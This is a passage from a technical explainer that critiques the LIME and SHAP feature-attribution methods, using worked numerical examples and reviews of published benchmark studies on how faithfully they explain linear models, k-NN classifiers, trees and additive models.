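where |S| is the number of features in S and the sum covers every set S that leaves out j. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before j. With two features, there are two possible sets and each gets a weight of one half, as in the table. (The formula in the main theorem of Lundberg and Lee uses these weights for sets that already include j, which for the full set requires the factorial of −1. van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, gives a definition with the correct weights.)

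Lundberg and Lee justify this rule by showing that only Shapley values meet three requirements. *Local accuracy* means the values and the average prediction add up to the model's output. *Missingness* means a feature absent from the input gets zero. *Consistency* means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its value must not fall.

van Batenburg checked the proof and found a gap. One more requirement is necessary, *symmetry*, which means that two features with identical contributions must get the same value. Lundberg and Lee had dismissed it as redundant. It is easy to see why it isn't by imagining a rule that always reveals fertiliser first. The rule meets the three other requirements, but suppose the farm's model were simply fertiliser × rainfall. The rule would then give fertiliser 0 and rainfall all 64 units, although the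 two play exactly the same part. With symmetry added, van Batenburg proves that Shapley values are the only solution. The correction leaves SHAP's numbers unchanged, but it means that the case for them also rests on accepting symmetry.

The number of sets doubles with every extra feature. With 21 lung-cancer features, each feature has more than a million sets S, so programs often use an approximation. Lundberg and Lee's *Kernel SHAP* fits a weighted linear surrogate, much as LIME does, but without bins. LIME's weights fall steadily as more features change, whereas Kernel SHAP gives the most weight to rows that keep either very few or nearly all of the input's values, because these weights make the surrogate's coefficients equal the Shapley values.

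### SHAP on a linear model

In a linear model with independent features, revealing a feature changes the expected prediction by the same amount in every order. There is nothing to average, and the SHAP value is

φⱼ = sⱼ × (xⱼ − mean of feature j)

The café's average temperature is 0, so SHAP gives +0.1s on the first day and −0.1s on the second. These values have opposite signs, like LIME's, but they are tiny and differ by exactly as much as the predictions do, with no jump at a bin boundary.

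For the 10-kilometre taxi ride, SHAP gives a contribution of −4 euros, the same as the tariff gives when the baseline is an average ride. Adding this to the average fare of 27 euros gives the correct fare of 23 euros. Lundberg and Lee's formula for linear models starts from the intercept instead, which is 3 euros here, so it gives a fare of −1 euro. The intercept is the right starting point only if the features' average contributions add up to zero, as they do for the café.

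When features are correlated, there are two ways to calculate v(S), and they may give different results even for a linear model. The depot's lorry that weighs 8 tonnes empty and 13 tonnes loaded carries 5 tonnes, while the average cargo is 7.5 tonnes. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP using the expected prediction given the known features, so learning one weight also changes the expected value of the other. Their shortcut for linear models instead treats the two weights as independent.

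| Version of SHAP | Loaded weight | Empty weight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the correlation | −2.5 | 0 | −2.5 |
| Assuming independence | −5.5 | +3 | −2.5 |

Both versions explain the same difference of 2.5 tonnes from the average. The first gives the empty weight zero because it carries no information about the cargo by itself and adds none once the loaded weight is known (each loaded weight occurs only once in the depot's data). The second follows the model's formula, which uses the empty weight. As with the depot's coefficients and covariances, the better version depends on whether the reader wants to learn about the depot or the formula. Anyone who publishes SHAP values for correlated features should therefore state which version they used.

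### Which question each number answers

The café now has four different numbers for the same feature of the same model. All of them are correct answers, but to different questions:

| Number | At 0.1 degrees | At −0.1 degrees | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | s | s | How much does the prediction change per extra degree? |
| LIME, four bins | +3.33s | −3.33s | How much higher is the average prediction in this quarter of temperatures than in the other three? |
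| LIME, five bins | 0 | 0 | How much higher is the average prediction in this fifth of temperatures than in the other four? |
| SHAP | +0.1s | −0.1s | How far does this temperature move the prediction from the average? |

Only the slope directly shows the café's owner whether a warmer day would bring in more money. At −0.1 degrees, both SHAP and LIME with four bins give temperature a negative value, and the owner might conclude that warmth is bad for business. SHAP's negative value means only that the day is colder than average, and LIME's means only that it falls in one of the colder quarters of the data.

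The README in LIME's official repository encourages a similar misreading. It explains a text classifier's chart by subtracting two words' bars from the predicted probability to estimate what the model would predict without those words. That makes sense for words, which are either present or absent, but a temperature always has a value. In the café example, subtracting the temperature's bar of 3.33s at 0.1 degrees gives a prediction of −3.23s relative to the constant, while an actual drop to −0.1 degrees, which is already in the next bin, gives −0.1s.

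Someone who knows that the model is linear can still recover the slope s from these numbers, though it is easier to read s from the model. They can divide the SHAP value by the temperature's distance from the mean, or LIME's coefficient by the difference between the bin means. The first method would require dividing by zero when the temperature is exactly average, and the second would with five bins.

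## What LIME returns for a nearest-neighbour classifier or a tree

k-NN classifiers and decision trees have no slopes that anyone could recover from LIME's bars. Their output stays constant within a region and jumps at its edge, but LIME still fits a weighted sum to it and draws a bar for each feature.

### Flat regions and sudden jumps

When each neighbour's vote counts equally, a k-NN classifier's score for a label is the fraction of the k neighbours with that label, so it can take only k + 1 values. The loan classifier uses k = 3, so its possible scores are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The applicant's score for approval is 2/3, and anyone with similar enough figures gets the same score. A tree likewise gives the same score to everyone who reaches the same leaf.

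If LIME generated all its rows very close to the applicant, every row would score 2/3 and every bar would be zero. The blank chart would be correct, because no tiny change affects the score, but it would not show what does affect it. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about explaining a tree by its slope, which is zero at practically every input.

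LIME avoids the blank chart by generating rows across the whole range of the data. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) notes that this makes the rows more like a global sample than a local one, and that the weights have to compensate. LIME's default bandwidth is too wide for them to do this well, so the bars for a k-NN classifier or a tree depend mostly on how the model behaves away from the instance being explained.

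Many of the generated rows, like the lorry that weighs 14 tonnes empty and 13 tonnes loaded, also lie far from any real record. The depot's linear model gave that lorry an obviously absurd cargo. A k-NN model with k = 1 would copy the cargo of the nearest real lorry. Two lorries tie for nearest, each 6 tonnes away and carrying 5 tonnes, so the model would predict a normal cargo of 5 tonnes. A k-NN model uses the nearest record however far away it is, and LIME can't detect a poor match from the output.

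With many features, nearly all the rows are like this. If each of the 21 lung-cancer scores had four bins, there would be about 4.4 trillion combinations, and the 700 patients could occupy at most 700 of them. Even two bins per score would give 2.1 million. The chart that Pathan and colleagues published for one patient therefore summarises the classifier's votes on patients who are almost all invented.

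LIME can generate impossible data even when a model has few features. *Investigating lightweight and interpretable machine learning models* studies stress detection, and its most accurate model was a k-NN classifier that used the mean and median time between heartbeats and the heart rate. The study applies LIME because non-experts might see the classifier as a black box. But the three features are nearly the same measurement, since a mean of one second between beats implies a heart rate of about 60 a minute. If they always fell in matching quarters of the data, about fifteen of every sixteen rows that LIME generated would combine values that could not occur together. A table with three columns could show the nearest neighbours instead.

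In *A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework*, Rahnama and Boström (2019) measured how far LIME's altered copies differ from real data. For each of 717 newsgroup posts, they compared the altered copies with the 20 training posts most similar to the original. The two sets differed significantly for all 717 posts, and the model's predictions on them differed significantly for 72 per cent. LIME alters a text by deleting words, so these figures don't apply directly to tables. Rahnama and Boström suggest using nearby training examples instead of altered copies.

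### A grid with one failure

LIME can cause trouble even when every row it generates is possible. Suppose a workshop tests a glue at every combination of four temperatures and four pressures, setting each of the press's two dials to 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5. Only the joint made at the lowest temperature and the highest pressure fails. The workshop uses the sixteen results in a k-NN classifier with k = 1, which returns 1 for "fails" and 0 for "holds". The two dials are independent, so every row LIME generates is a joint the workshop could make.

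A new joint has a temperature of 0.5 and a pressure of 0.6. Its nearest neighbour is the test at 0.5 and 0.5, which held, so the classifier returns 0. With bin edges at 1, 2 and 3, each combination of bins contains exactly one test, and the classifier returns that test's result everywhere inside it:

| Pressure | Temperature 0–1 | Temperature 1–2 | Temperature 2–3 | Temperature 3–4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
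| 3–4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2–3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1–2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0–1 (new joint) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0625 |

If all generated rows have equal weight, LIME's coefficients are differences between these averages. The new joint is in the first temperature column, which averages 0.25, and the other columns average 0, so temperature gets +0.25. The joint's pressure row averages 0, and the other three rows together average 0.25/3, or 0.083, so pressure gets −0.083.

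LIME's surrogate adds the column average to the row average and subtracts the overall average, which gives 0.25 + 0 − 0.0625 = 0.1875 for the new joint. A classifier with k = 1 cannot return 0.1875, and it returns 0 for this joint. The surrogate does no better on the combination that failed, predicting 0.4375. With a cut-off of 0.5, it would classify every joint as holding.

Unequal weights change the numbers but not necessarily the ranking:

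| Bandwidth | Temperature | Pressure | Surrogate's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.096 | −0.237 | 0.028 |
| 1.06 (the code's default) | +0.219 | −0.114 | 0.144 |
| 1.22 (squared bandwidth 1.5) | +0.227 | −0.106 | 0.155 |
| Very large (equal weights) | +0.250 | −0.083 | 0.188 |

Temperature comes first at any bandwidth above about 0.67, and pressure comes first below that.

### Reading the prediction directly

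Anyone with the sixteen results can see that no small change to the new joint changes the prediction. Raising the pressure past 3 makes the classifier predict failure, even if the temperature stays the same. Changing only the temperature never does, because every test in the bottom row held. In Barceló and colleagues' terms, the pressure, but not the temperature, is by itself a sufficient reason for the prediction.

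LIME ranks temperature first. When the weights are equal, the temperature bar is three times as long as the pressure bar. The signs are defensible, because low temperature is one of the two conditions for failure and low pressure rules failure out. But a worker who read the chart as advice about this joint would turn up the temperature, which changes nothing at this pressure, and might pay less attention to the pressure dial.

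If the chart showed just one feature, it would leave out pressure, the only feature that can change the prediction by itself. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) points out that LIME offers no guarantee about the set of features it selects.

The chart also doesn't show how close a joint is to a predicted failure. A joint with a pressure of 2.9 is 0.1 away from one, while the new joint is 2.4 away. The two would get identical charts, because each pressure lies in a row where every test held. Even a joint in the failing combination would have the same +0.25 for temperature.

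SHAP does better on this example. Averaged over the sixteen combinations, its values are +0.094 for temperature and −0.156 for pressure. Pressure therefore ranks first, and the two values add up to −0.0625, which is the prediction of 0 minus the average prediction.

### Why aligned regions distort explanations of trees

A tree could compute the same function as the glue classifier by checking whether the pressure is above 3 and whether the temperature is below 1. LIME would return the same bars for this tree, because it uses nothing from the model except its outputs. Garreau and von Luxburg proved a general result about such cases, which also covers random forests.

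They start from the fact that every leaf of a tree corresponds to a box in the space of inputs. The tree's output is a sum with one term per leaf, equal to the leaf's value inside its box and 0 outside. LIME's explanation of a sum is the sum of its explanations, so it is enough to know what LIME returns for a single box. (A box that crosses a bin edge can be cut into smaller ones.)

Suppose a box has the value 1 and lies within a single combination of bins. A feature gets a positive coefficient if the input shares the box's bin on that feature, and a negative one otherwise. With four bins and equal weights, the negative coefficient is a third as large in magnitude, which matches the +0.25 and −0.083 for the glue.

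With unequal weights, a box counts for less when it differs from the input in more features. But the weights ignore how far apart the differing bins are, so a box at the other end of the pressure range has as much influence as one in the next bin. Garreau and von Luxburg call the resulting bars artefacts and demonstrate them with a tree trained on a function that is flat except for one bump. LIME gave the first feature a large coefficient for two inputs that were far from the bump but in line with it on that feature, although the function was flat around both inputs. Garreau and von Luxburg suggest that weights based on actual distances might reduce the effect.

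LIME's bins can also hide a tree's most important cut-off. Politecnico di Torino's exercise includes a decision tree for diabetes that first splits patients at an HbA1c of 0.582 on the scaled data, and predicts diabetes for everyone above that value. Only 4 per cent of patients are above it, so the cut-off falls inside LIME's top-quarter bin. If two patients were just below and just above the cut-off, with all other features equal, LIME would give both the same explanation, apart from random noise, even if the tree predicted diabetes only for the second. For one patient in the exercise, the tree's own path has a single condition, HbA1c above 0.582, which is the whole reason for the prediction.

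### Does the effect fade with more features?

Garreau and von Luxburg say the artefacts are less visible in high dimension, because an input is less often aligned with a distant box. They also suspect that local variation matters more in complicated models. Their first point is fair for boxes with limits on many features. If a box covers one of four bins on each of m features, and the weights are equal, an aligned feature gets a coefficient of (1/4)^(m − 1), which is 0.25 for two features and 0.016 for four. With ten features, the box takes up about a millionth of the space, so 5,000 random rows would usually miss it and LIME would return a blank chart.

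But this reassurance depends on how many features limit the box, not on how many are in the data. Suppose the workshop records eighteen more measurements and the glue tree still splits only on temperature and pressure. LIME ignores the unused features, but its default bandwidth grows with the number of columns, so the coefficients go from +0.219 and −0.114 to +0.247 and −0.086. This makes the misleading ranking slightly stronger. The reassurance therefore applies least to small trees, which split on few features along any path and need LIME least because they are the easiest to read.

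k-NN usually uses every feature to compute distance, so adding features tends to make the regions more complicated. The artefacts may then fade, but more of the generated rows will be far from any real record.

Günther and colleagues show that SHAP has a related limit. They call an explanation *informative* if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other inputs that the prediction alone leaves possible. By this definition, SHAP is uninformative for trees of unlimited depth. The SHAP values for an input depend on the model's average output and on its outputs for rows that share at least one exact feature value with that input. A deep enough tree can put each of a finite set of other inputs in its own tiny box, and so give them almost any predictions without changing those quantities.

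If the user knows a limit on the tree's depth, SHAP becomes informative, because such a tree can have only so many leaves. This is a weak standard, since an explanation meets it by ruling out a single pattern. Günther and colleagues conjecture that a model can have useful local explanations for every input only if it is already simple, but people may be able to read such a model without them.

### Whether better bins would help

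*Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) traces part of the problem to how LIME turns bins into marks. Four bins can follow a model's boundaries fairly well, but LIME gives the three bins that don't contain the input the same mark, 0. In the glue example, pressures of 1.5 and 3.5 get the same mark, although the classifier treats them differently at low temperature.

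They also derive the coefficients for two features from average predictions in the row and column that contain the input. They say combinations outside both affect only the surrogate's intercept. But such combinations leave the coefficients unchanged only if the surrogate has no intercept, and LIME's has one. If the failed glue test had been at the highest temperature as well as the highest pressure, it would lie outside the new joint's row and column, but both features would still get coefficients of −0.083.

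Sokol and Flach recommend choosing bins with a decision tree, so that the bin edges follow changes in the model's output. They compared tree-based bins with quartile bins on four datasets, using the true outcomes instead of a model's predictions. On house prices, a tree with 80 leaves separated high and low values better than the 441 combinations of quartile bins that the data occupied. On a diabetes dataset, the tree needed 224 leaves to do better than 428 quartile combinations. They scored the trees on their own training data, which favours trees, although they note that the quartiles also came from the full data.

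Good bins alone don't make the linear surrogate accurate. Suppose the workshop splits temperature into bins only at 1 and pressure only at 3, where the classifier's output changes, and LIME samples the bins in proportion to the tests they contain. With equal weights, the coefficients for the new joint are +0.25 and −0.25, and the surrogate still predicts 0.1875. The coefficients are now equal in size, but a weighted sum can't represent the rule that failure requires both low temperature and high pressure.

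Sokol and Flach therefore also recommend a tree as the surrogate. A three-leaf tree would match the glue classifier exactly. If it tested pressure first, its path for the new joint would be just "pressure at most 3". If it tested temperature first, the path would add a needless condition on temperature. Either first split separates the failures equally well, so the choice could depend on a detail of the software. The workshop could remove the needless condition with an exact check, but it could run the same check on the original results without a surrogate.

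### When the average is worth knowing

The best defence of LIME is that its calculation is correct. The classifier predicts failure for a quarter of the combinations at the lowest temperature and for none at higher temperatures, so +0.25 is the correct difference. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, argue that explanations are statistics of complicated functions, and that researchers should think carefully about which human questions these statistics answer. On this view, the mistake is to use an average over many joints as a reason for one prediction.

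Someone might want the average. Suppose the workshop must fix one temperature for the whole year, while customers' orders require all four pressures equally often. The manager should avoid the lowest temperature, which raises the predicted failure rate by 0.25. But this decision concerns a year's production, not the new joint, and the manager can get the 0.25 by counting test failures, one in four at the lowest temperature and none in twelve at the others. LIME's default weights would make the answer slightly worse, because they favour combinations that resemble one particular joint.

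If customers usually ordered high pressure with high temperature, the manager would need an average over real orders instead of LIME's samples, which draw temperature and pressure independently. The manager could get this by grouping last year's orders by temperature and averaging the model's predictions in each group.

At least one online course has students explain a k-NN classifier with LIME as an exercise. Politecnico di Torino's 2026 course has them retrieve and examine the neighbours instead, and it describes a tree's structure as the explanation, with no separate method needed. The LIME exercise could still be worthwhile if students also looked at the neighbours and tried changing the feature with the longest bar. In the glue example, they would find that raising the temperature has no effect.

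## Testing LIME and SHAP on models whose contributions are known

Gosiewska and Biecek (2020), in *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, trained a random forest on passenger data from the Titanic and explained one prediction with both LIME and SHAP. The forest gave a two-year-old boy in second class a 96 per cent chance of survival. The two explanations disagreed about the sign of every feature:

| Method | Age | Sex | Class |
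|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | −0.16 | +0.41 | −0.03 |
| SHAP | +0.41 | −0.09 | +0.24 |

SHAP's explanation is plausible because it fits what people know about the lifeboats, where women and children went first, but that doesn't show it is faithful to the model. Checking which explanation was faithful would require following the votes of every tree in the forest. Gosiewska and Biecek attributed the disagreement to interactions between features, and expected LIME and SHAP to give similar results on additive models.

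In an additive model, each feature's contribution is a term in the model's own sum, so researchers can run LIME or SHAP on the model as if it were a black box and compare the result with the terms. A poor match is more informative than a close one, because a method that can't recover a simple sum is unlikely to do better on a more complicated model, while a method that can may still fail on a random forest.

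### Forty datasets

*Can local explanation techniques explain linear additive models?* (Rahnama, Bütepage et al., 2023) ran this test on 40 public datasets. It used linear regressions to predict amounts on 20 of them, and two types of classifier, logistic regression and Gaussian naive Bayes, on the other 20. Naive Bayes treats each feature separately, comparing how common its value is among cases with each label. If a body temperature is four times as common among ill people as among healthy ones, it adds log 4, or 1.39, to the log-odds of illness.

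A feature's true score was its term in the sum, which was weight times value for the two regressions and the logarithm of the ratio for naive Bayes. For the classifiers, Rahnama and colleagues used LIME and SHAP to explain the log-odds, because the terms aren't additive on the probability scale. They ranked the features by the absolute value of their scores and computed the correlation between the true ranking and the explainer's. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. They expected an accurate method to average above about 0.7, and certainly not below 0.5.

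They also tested a simpler method that replaces one feature's value with values from other rows and averages the change in the output.

| Model | LIME | SHAP | Replacing one feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.885 | 0.920 | 0.677 |
| Logistic regression | 0.258 | 0.212 | 0.237 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.137 | 0.228 | 0.115 |

LIME and SHAP passed on linear regression, scoring at least 0.74 on every dataset, but failed on average for both classifiers. For logistic regression, LIME scored 0.918 and SHAP 0.900 on measurements of banknotes, but they scored −0.086 and −0.061 on Adult, a collection of American census records. LIME's scores for individual people in the census data covered the whole scale, and a user with a single chart couldn't know whether it was accurate. Rahnama and colleagues concluded that people cannot currently trust these explanations for high-stakes classification.

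The gap between the two regressions is odd, though. The log-odds of a logistic regression are a weighted sum, just like the output of a linear regression, and LIME and SHAP use only a model's outputs, so they cannot distinguish the two. Rahnama and colleagues suggest in their conclusion that the methods did badly because they fit linear surrogates to probabilities, but in their set-up the methods explain log-odds.

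Judging by their published scores, the data is a more likely explanation. Six of the 20 classification datasets have only numerical features, and on these the logistic regression scores average 0.84 for LIME and 0.68 for SHAP. On the other 14, which have categorical features such as occupation or region, both methods average 0.01.

Much of this probably comes from how Rahnama and colleagues coded categories. They gave each category its own column, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Suppose a lender's model has a column for "lives in the north" with a weight of 2, and 40 per cent of customers live there. For a customer in the south, the true score is 2 × 0 = 0. SHAP compares the customer with the average, so it returns 2 × (0 − 0.4) = −0.8. Both numbers are defensible, but a customer has a 0 in most such columns, so many features tie at zero in the true ranking, while SHAP puts them in some order.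 Rahnama and colleagues acknowledge that their measure becomes unreliable when many features are unimportant.

### Errors on additive models

In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) compared the contributions themselves, including their signs. They used cosine distance, which treats each list of contributions as an arrow. The distance is 0 if two arrows point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles, and 2 if they point in opposite directions.

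The tests on real data used two kinds of additive model. One fits a smooth curve to each feature, and the other adds up the outputs of small neural networks, one for each term. The data covered Boston house prices, COMPAS records on reoffending, home-equity credit from FICO, and shrunken MNIST digits.

| Data | Model | LIME's error | SHAP's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | curves | 0.709 | 0.001 |
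| Boston | neural networks | 0.182 | 0.001 |
| COMPAS | curves | 0.781 | 0.000 |
| COMPAS | neural networks | 0.062 | 0.001 |
| FICO | curves | 0.949 | 0.003 |
| FICO | neural networks | 0.193 | 0.001 |
| MNIST | image network | 0.253 | 0.049 |

SHAP's tiny errors match the theory. In an additive model without pair terms, a feature's SHAP value is the height of its curve minus the curve's average height. Carmichael and Scheirer added the average back before comparing, so any remaining error had to come from approximation.

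This makes SHAP accurate here but mostly redundant, because anyone with the model can read the same heights from its curves. SHAP also takes more computation. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (November 2026) compares Kernel SHAP with the exact formula on a logistic regression. The two agreed to within 0.000005, with a correlation of 1.000. The formula takes one subtraction and one multiplication per feature, while Kernel SHAP evaluated the model 10,000 times for each case.

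LIME's values were often wrong when read as contributions. On the FICO curves, the vector of LIME values was nearly orthogonal to the vector of true contributions. This contradicts Gosiewska and Biecek's expectation that LIME and SHAP would agree on additive models.

However, part of LIME's error comes from how its coefficients were converted into contributions. The coefficients are slopes, and Carmichael and Scheirer multiplied each one by the feature's value to get a contribution. This works for a straight line through zero but not for a curve. Take an applicant whose income contributes +0.6 and savings +0.3. The income curve is flat at this point, and the savings curve is a straight line through zero. A line that matched the model perfectly around this applicant would have a slope of zero for income. Multiplying slopes by values would give 0 for income and +0.3 for savings, an error of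 0.55. The neural networks may have learned straighter curves than the other models, which would help explain LIME's better results on them.

The mismatch makes LIME less to blame, but its users are just as likely to be misled. A person who sees no bar for income will probably conclude that income didn't count, even though it was the strongest point in the applicant's favour.

### When features interact

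Carmichael and Scheirer also generated 2,000 formulas at random, such as

x₁ + e^(x₄) + log(x₁x₄) + x₄/x₁

The errors of all the methods grew with the number of features, the number of interactions, and the number of features in each interaction, though SHAP still did best. LIME failed to run on many of the formulas, and those it ran on were simpler, so it seemed to improve as features were added.

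When features interact, it is unclear which numbers to compare. The farm model, fertiliser × (rainfall − 2), has a single term, which equals 48 in the wet field, but SHAP splits this into 16 for fertiliser and 32 for rainfall. Carmichael and Scheirer add up the explainer's numbers for features that share a term and compare the totals, which are both 48 here. This is fair because the formula doesn't define a correct way to divide the 48, but it also means the test can't detect a bad division.

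If all the features shared one term in the model, any explainer whose contributions added up to the prediction would get a perfect score. Carmichael and Scheirer therefore report how finely each comparison separated the features, with 1 meaning that every feature was compared on its own. SHAP's comparisons scored 0.979 on Boston, 0.659 on FICO and 0.5 on MNIST, so its good result on Boston is stronger evidence of accuracy than its good result on FICO.

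Carmichael and Scheirer were surprised that a version of SHAP designed for correlated features did worse than the ordinary one, with an error of 0.111 on the Boston curves. The lorry depot example may explain why, since there the version designed for correlated features gave the empty weight a score of zero although the formula uses it. Carmichael and Scheirer took the formula as the right answer, so their test would count such a score as an error. A test based on the data instead could have reversed the ranking of the two versions.

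### One explanation, three right answers

Researchers disagree about what the right answer is even for a plain weighted sum. Consider again the lender whose model adds 0.8 to the log-odds for each year in a job and subtracts 0.5 for each missed payment. An applicant has two years in the job and one missed payment, while the average applicant has three years and none. SHAP returns −0.8 for the job and −0.5 for the missed payment if it uses the average applicant as its baseline. The table compares this explanation with three possible right answers:

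| Right answer | Job | Missed payment | Cosine distance from SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | +0.8 | −0.5 | 1.44 |
| Coefficient times value | +1.6 | −0.5 | 1.65 |
| Difference from the average applicant | −0.8 | −0.5 | 0 |

SHAP is either perfect or misleading, depending on the row. If the test ignores signs and compares only rankings, as Rahnama and colleagues' test did, SHAP is perfect in all three rows because the job always ranks first.

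Rahnama and colleagues object to an earlier benchmark, OpenXAI, because it treated the coefficients of a logistic regression as the right answer. Coefficients are the same for every applicant, so they can't be the contributions to one applicant's prediction. Carmichael and Scheirer make the same objection to other earlier tests. The objection is right for explainers that are supposed to return contributions, as SHAP is, but the coefficient is the fairer comparison for a method that estimates slopes.

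Multiplying the coefficient by the value also makes the contribution depend on the choice of zero for the scale. At 10 degrees Celsius, temperature contributes 10s to the café's takings. If the owner switches to Fahrenheit, the same day is 50 degrees and the coefficient falls from s to s/1.8, so the contribution becomes 27.8s. The intercept drops to compensate, so the prediction stays the same. The SHAP value doesn't change either, because the coefficient times the distance from the average temperature is the same in both units.

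Such choices affected Rahnama and colleagues' own results. On logistic regression with standardised features, LIME scored higher than SHAP, 0.258 to 0.212. With min–max scaling, SHAP scored higher, 0.239 to 0.165, although the classifiers were about as accurate as before. A statistical test found no reliable difference between the methods on either type of classifier, so these scores are a poor basis for choosing between them. The results also depend on the measure of similarity. SHAP passed on the linear regressions when judged by rank, but its cosine similarity there averaged only 0.075, where 1 is perfect. Some of that gap may come from contributions with the wrong sign, which the rankings ignored.

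The choice between log-odds and probability makes less difference in the lender's case. SHAP's rule splits the fall in probability from 0.802 to 0.525 into −0.171 for the job and −0.106 for the missed payment. The job's contribution is 1.61 times that of the missed payment, compared with 1.60 times in log-odds.

The claim that SHAP fails on logistic regression therefore depends heavily on the baseline. The freight study found that SHAP agreed almost perfectly with a formula that uses SHAP's own baseline. That agreement shows that the software calculates what it is meant to, but not that applicants want to know how they differ from the average. Changing the baseline helps LIME less, because its default bins can make a feature's bar vanish whatever its coefficient, as Garreau and von Luxburg proved.

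### A zero for the only feature that matters

Another possible right answer comes from logic. Suppose a swimming pool charges members 10 euros on any day, and non-members 12 euros at weekends and 4 on weekdays. When a member comes on a Saturday, membership alone is a sufficient reason for the 10-euro price, because the day makes no difference to members.

SHAP starts from the average price. If the four combinations of visitor and day are equally common, that is 9 euros.

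| Order | Membership | Weekend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership first | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Weekend first | −1 | +2 | +1 |
| Average (SHAP) | 0 | +1 | +1 |

SHAP attributes the whole euro to the weekend, which has no effect on the price, and none of it to membership, which determines the price. The calculation is exact, so more computing time would not help. A member who saw this explanation might come back on a Tuesday to save money, but would still pay 10 euros.

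The example follows a method from *The Explanation Game* (2025), which starts with a model whose important features are obvious, then adjusts outputs that don't affect the prediction being explained until the SHAP scores mislead. Here, raising the weekday price for non-members from 4 to 8 euros changes the member's explanation to −0.5 for membership and +0.5 for the weekend, although members' prices stay the same.

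A regression tree in the survey by Marques-Silva has the same problem. Its published averages give SHAP scores of 0, −1/16 and −1/4 for the three features. Yet fixing the first feature alone, which has a score of 0, makes the expected output equal the predicted value of 1/2. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) extends the criticism to models with continuous inputs and outputs, and states that exact SHAP scores mislead on arbitrarily many models.

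A defender of SHAP could reply that the weekend does raise the expected price, from 9 euros to 11, and that SHAP is only meant to divide up the difference between a prediction and the average. This describes SHAP's calculation fairly, but few people who ask why they paid 10 euros want to know how strangers' prices affect the average. The critics' case is weaker on frequency, because they build their examples on purpose, and even arbitrarily many bad cases don't show how often a trained model is one of them.

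The problem also requires an interaction. In a purely additive model, if one feature fixes the output, all the other terms must be constant and SHAP gives them zero. The criticism therefore applies to trees and k-NN classifiers but leaves SHAP's good results on additive amounts intact. (Labels are different, because one large term can settle a yes-or-no decision while smaller terms still contribute to the log-odds.)

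*Shapley Revisited* (2025), a paper on database queries, suggests replacing SHAP scores with other measures based on the Shapley value. In the pool example, one could give a set of features the value 1 if it determines the price and 0 if it doesn't. Shapley's rule then gives membership 1 and the weekend 0. This method requires working out which sets determine the prediction, which is NP-hard for some models, such as k-NN with Manhattan distance and k = 3.

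### Rounding people's ages

*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, November 2026) examined the effect of rounding a feature before the model receives it. The model was a random forest that predicts from the Adult census data whether people earn more than $50,000. Patel kept the forest fixed and replaced each age with the midpoint of its bin, using six different sets of bins. In the coarsest set with equal-width bins, every age under about 41 became 29.

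Patel first measured the noise that random sampling causes in LIME's and SHAP's scores. For the 120 people in the test, rounding moved SHAP's typical score for age by 2.4 to 59 times its noise across all six sets of bins. LIME's change exceeded its noise for only two sets. On a common scale, LIME's noise was about five times SHAP's, so LIME was not the steadier method, and small changes in its scores were harder to detect.

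The forest's predictions hardly changed, with at most 5.8 per cent of people getting a different label. But between 45 and 94 per cent kept their label and had a clearly different SHAP score for age. The order of the features stayed nearly the same, so somebody who reads only the three longest bars would not notice that the exact contribution of age had changed.

The changes in SHAP's scores may not be errors. Patel proves that rounding has the same effect on Kernel SHAP as explaining the original forest with everybody's age rounded. With the coarse bins, a 20-year-old gets the explanation for a 29-year-old. Because nobody knows the true contributions in a random forest, the experiment can't show whether the scores were right before or after rounding. An additive model with an age curve would allow that check.

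By default, Kernel SHAP's software may select some features and give the rest a score of exactly zero, which creates ties in any ranking. Patel turned this selection off as a precaution. If Rahnama and colleagues left it on in their earlier tests, that might explain why SHAP scored only 0.223 on spam e-mail data with 58 numerical features, where LIME scored 0.856.

### Repairs that fit better

Several researchers have tried to improve LIME by making its surrogate match the model more closely. In December 2025 Shrestha and colleagues proposed HF-LIME, which draws its samples from a ball around the input and replaces the straight-line surrogate with one built from *hinge functions*, which are zero up to some point and then rise in a straight line. They measured the typical difference between the surrogate's outputs and the model's on five datasets. HF-LIME's error was on average 64.8 per cent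 below LIME's. It was 32 per cent below that of LEMON, an earlier variant that samples from a ball but keeps the straight line. LEMON's error was already 47 per cent below LIME's, so most of the improvement came from the sampling.

LIME sometimes fit very poorly. For a neural network trained on breast cancer data, its error at the default bandwidth was 0.985, while always guessing a probability of 0.5 could never give an error above 0.5. The comparison between LIME and the repairs somewhat favours the repairs, because they were fitted on samples from the same kind of ball as the test samples.

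In March 2026 Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, replaced the straight line with a decision tree whose sharp cut-offs become gradual, so that a program can fine-tune them like a neural network. They report R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. The new surrogate did best on seven of eight datasets. The two housing datasets gave very different results:

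| Surrogate | California house prices | Ames house prices |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.297 | 0.865 |
| Ordinary tree | 0.890 | 0.506 |
| Neural decision tree | 0.960 | 0.713 |

On the California data, an ordinary tree already provided most of the gain, and on the Ames data the straight line was best. The new explanations also varied more between runs on some datasets. For handwritten digits, average similarity between runs fell from 0.980 to 0.816. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos argue that this variation can increase the chance of finding the most faithful explanation. It might, but a user with ten different explanations could not tell which was the most faithful.

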